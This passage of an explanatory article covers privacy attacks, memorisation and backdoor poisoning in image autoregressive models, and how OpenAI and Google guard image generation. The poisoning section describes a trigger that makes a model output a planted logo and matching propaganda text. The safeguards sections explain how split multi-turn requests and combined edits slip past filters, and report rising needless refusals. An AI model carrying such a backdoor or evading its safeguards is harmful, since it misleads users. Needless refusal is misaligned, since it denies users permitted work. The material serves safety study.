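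In *Privacy Attacks on Image AutoRegressive Models*, Kowalczuk, Dubiński and colleagues (2025) used the same kind of comparison for the next-scale model VAR and for RAR, which learns to predict image tokens in shuffled orders. For MAR, which uses continuous tokens, they adapted tests based on its diffusion loss. They also ran dataset inference, which combines the scores of many images to test whether a whole collection was in the training data. The table gives their corrected results.

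| Model | Best text test | Adapted test | Images needed for dataset inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAR, smallest | 1.6% | 3.1% | 100 |
| VAR, largest | 16.7% | 94.6% | 4 |
| RAR, largest | 14.6% | 49.8% | 8 |
| MAR, largest | 2.2% | 3.4% | 300 |
| Diffusion models, highest exposure | – | 6.4% | 200 |

Much of the difference between VAR's 94.6% and the diffusion models' 6.4% could come from model size and the strength of the tests. The largest VAR has 2.1 billion parameters, about twice as many as the largest diffusion model in the comparison, and the smallest VAR was less exposed than the most exposed diffusion model. Kowalczuk and colleagues also ran the same simple test on every model, based only on the model's training loss. The largest VAR scored 5.0% and the largest RAR 5.7%, while every diffusion model scored about 1%, no better than guessing. The gap is much smaller on this test,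 but it remains even for the smallest VAR, which scored 1.5%.

Both studies found that larger models were easier to test. Yu and colleagues also found next-scale models easier to test than other autoregressive designs. Kowalczuk and colleagues argue the opposite when comparing VAR, a next-scale model, with RAR, but their corrected figures for two models of similar size (9.3% for VAR and 8.7% for RAR) slightly favour Yu and colleagues' view.

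These models were trained on ImageNet, which has fewer than 1.3 million training images. The results may not hold for commercial models, whose training data is far larger and usually secret. Captions may increase exposure, though. A small VAR trained on captioned images scored 6.1%, twice the score of the version that used only category labels.

### Reproducing training images

A model can also memorise a picture well enough to reproduce it. For each model they tested, Kowalczuk and colleagues chose 5,000 ImageNet pictures whose tokens the model predicted unusually well. They gave the model the first tokens of each picture and let it complete the rest. The largest VAR reproduced 698 pictures almost exactly, the largest RAR 36 and the largest MAR five. The same method reproduced no pictures from outside the training set.

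For comparison, earlier work generated 175 million pictures with a diffusion model to find 50 memorised ones. The two experiments are not equivalent, because the autoregressive models received part of each picture. The new result proves that VAR memorised these pictures, but not that someone could recover them without having that part.

Memorisation also seems to be concentrated in different layers depending on the model's design. *Localizing and Mitigating Memorization in Image Autoregressive Models* (2025) reports that it shifts from early to deeper layers across VAR's scales, and is concentrated in the middle and later layers of RAR. Knowing which layers are involved could help developers reduce memorisation without retraining the whole model.

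### Why exact probabilities help both sides

Kowalczuk and colleagues give three reasons why autoregressive models may reveal more about their training images than diffusion models do. First, a membership test can use an autoregressive model's exact token probabilities, but with a diffusion model it has only the model's estimate of the noise. Second, an autoregressive model learns from many predictions for each training image. Third, every token adds some new evidence, while a diffusion model's predictions at different noise levels largely repeat one another.

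MAR supports the first reason, because it does not output token probabilities and was the hardest of the autoregressive models to test. But it also differs from VAR and RAR in other ways, which could explain the difficulty instead.

An auditor and an attacker run the same privacy test, so a developer cannot easily help one without helping the other. Adding noise to the probabilities gave VAR and RAR some protection but greatly reduced image quality. A company can instead keep the probabilities private and return only finished pictures, but this also prevents an artist from running the test independently. Keeping the probabilities private is not possible for a model with public weights, because anyone can calculate them.

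For dataset inference, an auditor also needs similar images that the model did not train on, to compare with the suspected ones. If an artist's early paintings were in the training data and the comparison uses later ones in a different style, the test may detect the change of style rather than the effect of training.

### Poisoned training data

Sharing one sequence between text and images also creates a new way to tamper with a model. In a backdoor attack, someone plants examples in the training data, or alters the model directly, so that the model behaves normally until a trigger appears. Researchers had already demonstrated such attacks on language models and diffusion models. *Token by Token, Compromised* (Braun, Grebe and colleagues, 2026) extended them to unified autoregressive models.

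The effect can spread from pictures to words because the model conditions its text on the image tokens it has just generated. A trigger in a request can therefore produce a picture with a planted logo or political symbol, followed by text promoting the same message. Braun and colleagues found that tampering with 1% of the training examples was enough to create this link. On Janus-Pro, the attack succeeded 63.1% of the time on average. One per cent is a small number of examples in a fine-tuning dataset, but tens of millions in a pre-training dataset of several billion.

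They also propose a defence that trains the model in both directions on overlapping pairs of images and text. This greatly reduced the attack's success while preserving the model's general usefulness. *BadDreamer* (2026) describes a similar attack on an autoregressive model that predicts future frames of driving video, where a planted trigger can change the predicted events on the road.

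## How do companies guard image generation inside a chatbot?

By November 2026, people were creating 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's products (OpenAI, *Introducing Images 2.6*, 2026), up from more than 3 billion eight weeks earlier (OpenAI, *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5*, 2026). Four billion a week is about 6,600 images a second, so software has to make almost every decision about what to allow. A filter that wrongly blocked 1% of those images would block 40 million a week.

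According to OpenAI's March 2025 addendum on GPT-4o, the chat model can decline a request, one set of filters checks the prompt, and another checks the finished picture. Extra rules protect minors and real people. Pictures from OpenAI's newer image models also carry marks that show their origin.

### Refusals by the chat model

The chat model decides whether to start generating an image, and OpenAI attributes the model's refusals to post-training. This reuses a language-model safety method, but it affects only the decision to generate an image, not the image tokens. It would work just as well with a diffusion model. When ChatGPT passed requests to DALL·E 3, the chat model could decline them in the same way.

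OpenAI ran its tests on three sets of prompts, once with only the filters and once with the chat model's refusals as well. The first set came from outside testers who tried to get around the safeguards, the second from software that imitated such attacks, and the third from realistic situations. The table restates the results as failure rates. A refusal is needless if OpenAI's rules allow the request.

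| Test prompts | Unsafe output, filters only | Unsafe output, with chat model | Needless refusals, filters only | Needless refusals, with chat model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human attacks | 4.5% | 2.9% | 5.9% | 14.4% |
| Automated attacks | 3.1% | 2.5% | 10.1% | 17.0% |
| Realistic situations | 7.1% | 6.8% | 0.4% | 0.7% |

On the human attacks, the chat model removed about a third of the unsafe outputs that had got past the filters, but needless refusals more than doubled. It made little difference in realistic situations. The filters were on in both runs, so the results don't show how much the chat model would stop without them.

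### Filters on the prompt and the picture

Image filters are older than chatbots that generate images. CompVis' *Model Card for stable-diffusion-safety-checker* describes a CLIP-based filter for the diffusion model Stable Diffusion, which identifies sexual and other "not safe for work" images. OpenAI still uses similar classifiers, but its main filter is now a model that takes in text and images and reasons about written content policies. This applies a language-model method to checking images. This filter needs only the request and the pixels, so it works the same way however the image generator is designed.

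The check on the prompt has changed in the same way. In April 2026, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* described it as a set of safety classifiers, but by September the *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* described policy checks by a language model.

The earlier card reports the share of forbidden pictures that each of the two layers would have caught. OpenAI used prompts designed to produce such pictures, and an AI grader judged each result ten times to decide whether it broke the rules. OpenAI tested the standard mode and a thinking mode, in which the system reasons and can search the web before generating an image.

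| Result | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Forbidden images, as a share of all images | 22.0% | 6.7% |
| Forbidden images caught by the prompt layer | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Forbidden images caught by the image layer | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Forbidden images caught by at least one layer | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Forbidden images missed, as a share of all images | 0.9% | 0.8% |

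Running both layers is worthwhile because they make largely separate mistakes. In standard mode, the prompt layer caught 60 of the 87 forbidden pictures that the image layer missed. That is 69%, close to the prompt layer's overall rate of 77%.

Thinking mode produced far fewer forbidden pictures than standard mode (6.7% versus 22.0%) because OpenAI had trained the model to turn harmful requests into safe ones. But the filters missed a larger share of thinking mode's forbidden pictures, so about as many got through as in standard mode. The training probably eliminated the obvious cases and left subtle ones that are also harder for filters to catch, though OpenAI did not test this explanation. Thinking mode's lower rate would matter much more if the filters failed.

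These figures also depend on the grader. If a picture fooled both the grader and the filters, it counted as safe.

For Images 2.5, OpenAI tested two models, Sunburst and Flare. Sunburst showed the user an unsafe image in 1.09% of cases and Flare in 1.41%, compared with 1.64% for Images 2.0 on the same prompts. The differences were not statistically significant. Images 2.0 did worse in this test than in its own system card, so rates from different cards are not comparable.

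Sunburst's results varied by type of harm:

| Requests for | Safe image | Blocked | Unsafe image shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% |
| Violence or gore | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.64% |
| Help with wrongdoing | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% |

Assuming every blocked request would have produced an unsafe image, the filters stopped 99% of unsafe sexual images but only 78% of images that would help with wrongdoing. Nudity is visible in the picture, but detecting that a diagram would help someone commit a crime requires interpreting its content.

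Neither of these 2026 cards reports needless refusals, so it is hard to tell how often the newer safeguards block ordinary users' harmless requests. The 2025 results show that such refusals can rise sharply when a company adds a layer of safeguards.

### Pictures that contain instructions

An image model that can draw dense text and accurate diagrams can reveal dangerous knowledge, much as a chatbot can. OpenAI prompted Images 2.0 for pictures, such as infographics, that could help a novice make dangerous substances like biotoxins. A bioweapons expert checked the pictures and found a few accurate enough that they might help. OpenAI therefore applied the safeguards it uses for models with high capability in biology and wrote a version of its biological safety policy for images.

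For Images 2.5, OpenAI reused its language-model tests more directly. It gave the image model existing questions about biology and cybersecurity and told it to draw a picture containing its written reasoning and a final answer. Graders marked only the final answer in the picture, using the same criteria as for text. Neither model reached OpenAI's threshold for high capability in either field, but OpenAI kept the biological safeguards as a precaution. This method would work for any generator that can draw legible text, including a diffusion model.

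### Minors and real people

OpenAI's oldest tools for protecting children compare uploads with known abuse images. Software reduces each picture to a short digital fingerprint and checks it against a list of fingerprints from OpenAI's child safety team and a library vetted by Thorn, a child-protection organisation. This method, called hash matching, can find only pictures that someone has already identified, so OpenAI also uses a Thorn classifier on uploads and newly generated images. After a confirmed match, OpenAI rejects the upload, bans the account and reports the case to NCMEC, the US clearing house for such material.

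At launch, OpenAI also did not allow users to edit realistic pictures of children with GPT-4o, so it adapted a classifier from its video product Sora to recognise them. In a test on almost 4,000 images, the classifier found 97% of the realistic pictures of children, but 20% of the pictures it flagged were something else. It recognised only 78% of photographed adults as adults, partly because OpenAI had set it to treat borderline cases as children.

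A larger share of blocks would probably be needless in normal use than in the test. Children appeared in more than a quarter of the test images, and the classifier wrongly flagged about 9% of the others. If children appeared in one upload in 20 and the error rates stayed the same, about two-thirds of the flagged images would show no realistic child.

OpenAI also sets stricter limits for users it believes are under 18. These limits depend on who is asking rather than on the picture and would work with any generator.

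OpenAI had tried to stop its DALL·E models from depicting any public figures, but it allowed GPT-4o to depict adult public figures, subject to its other content rules, and let those people opt out. *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, by OpenAI's head of model behaviour, describes a shift from blanket refusals in sensitive areas to a focus on preventing real-world harm. OpenAI was more cautious about living artists and added a refusal for requests to imitate their style.

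### Edits, combined images and long conversations

When users can edit uploaded photos, it is harder to judge a request from its parts. A portrait of a neighbour is harmless, and so is a prompt to show "this person" in handcuffs outside a police station, but together they produce false evidence against a real person. The prompt doesn't identify the person and the portrait doesn't reveal the intended edit, so a filter that examines only one of them can miss the problem. The finished picture may look like an ordinary news photograph.

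OpenAI says its safeguards for Images 2.5 include analyzing the prompt and the uploaded images together to detect malicious edits. This should also help when someone combines several photographs, because a filter that checks them one at a time may find nothing wrong with any of them.

A user can also spread a harmful request over several messages. For example, a user might ask for a man asleep on a pavement, then for a puddle beside his head, and finally for the puddle to be dark red. No single request mentions violence. The filter on the finished image has the best chance of catching this because the blood is visible whatever the user typed. When the harm depends on who is in the picture or why the user wants it, the chat model has an advantage because it can draw on the whole conversation. OpenAI promotes GPT-4o's ability to build on earlier text and images in a chat as a feature.

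OpenAI's filter for Images 2.5 checks everything that reaches the image generator, but the system card doesn't specify how much of the earlier conversation that includes. It also doesn't give separate failure rates for edits or long conversations. In UniSAFE, attacks on Gemini succeeded more often over several turns of editing than in a single request for a new picture.

### Marks of origin

Provenance marks help people find out later that a picture came from an AI system, but they don't block anything. OpenAI uses two kinds. The first is metadata that follows an industry standard called C2PA. It records a picture's origin in the file but disappears if someone takes a screenshot. The second is an invisible watermark. For Images 2.0, OpenAI paired the watermark with its own internal detection tools, and Images 2.5 uses SynthID, from Google DeepMind.

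OpenAI also offers a public tool that checks for these marks. In July 2026 the company added SynthID to audio, and in October it extended its provenance work to text in the EU to comply with the AI Act.

C2PA metadata works with any generator and is not a language-model method. It is less clear whether SynthID depends on how a model generates pictures, because OpenAI's system card doesn't specify whether SynthID marks image tokens or finished pixels. But SynthID is probably not tied to one company's image tokeniser, because OpenAI could adopt it from a competitor and it also covers audio.

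### Google's account of its safeguards

Google DeepMind publishes much less about how well its safeguards work. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* (2025), on the model also known as Nano Banana Pro, and *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026) list the same safeguards but give no failure rates.

Most of the methods listed in the model cards are familiar from training language models, including data filtering, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human and "critic" feedback. The only listed safeguard outside the model is safety filtering in the product. Diffusion models can use versions of all these methods. Both Gemini models build on general Gemini 3 models, so they may have inherited some safe behaviour, but it's unclear from the cards whether the safety training included generated images.

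Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, its most capable general model at the time, for the company's most severe categories of risk. From those results it concluded that Gemini 3.1 Flash Image was also unlikely to reach the danger thresholds, and it did not test the image model separately. That inference is reasonable for dangerous knowledge, because a picture from the smaller model is unlikely to contain expertise that the larger one lacks. It would be a poor way to predict refusals, because open unified models that refuse harmful requests in text often draw the same kind of content.

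### What changes for video

OpenAI's Images 2.6 can already make GIFs, so a filter has to judge the whole sequence of frames. Frames that are acceptable separately can form a harmful clip, such as the false embrace between political rivals in SafeGen-Bench.

Running an image filter on every frame of a video gives it more chances to block a harmless clip. A five-second clip at 24 frames a second has 120 frames. If the filter wrongly flagged one harmless frame in 1,000, and its errors were independent, it would block about 11% of harmless clips. The true figure would be lower because neighbouring frames look alike, so errors would tend to occur together. Checking only a few frames reduces computation and false alarms but can miss something that appears briefly. Sound has to be checked separately, so OpenAI's safeguards for Sora 2 included audio transcripts.

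How early a filter can stop a video could depend on the generator's design. A model that produces video frame by frame could stop as soon as a filter flagged a frame, saving the computation needed to finish the clip. A diffusion model that works on the whole clip at once has no finished frames to check until the end.

### Models that anyone can download

Someone who runs a model on their own computer can leave out every filter around it. Meta avoided this problem with Chameleon in 2024 by withholding the weights for generating images, so the public version could read images but only write text. This also prevented outside researchers, including Peng and colleagues, from testing image generation, the part that most needed testing.

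Developers of later open models, including Janus-Pro, Bagel and Show-o2, did release their image generators, but none of these three models refuses harmful image requests.

NVIDIA's Nemotron-Labs-Image depends even more on the software around it, because NVIDIA trained it only to produce images and did not reward it for safety. In NVIDIA's larger system, the language model that plans the picture could refuse a request, but a user can run the image model without that language model.

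Developers who build a product on such a model can add their own checks. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes a free filter that accepts text and images and scores them for each category of harm. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* announced a new tool for detecting abuse images. These tools can protect the customers of a company that installs them, but they don't stop a user who downloads the weights to make harmful pictures.
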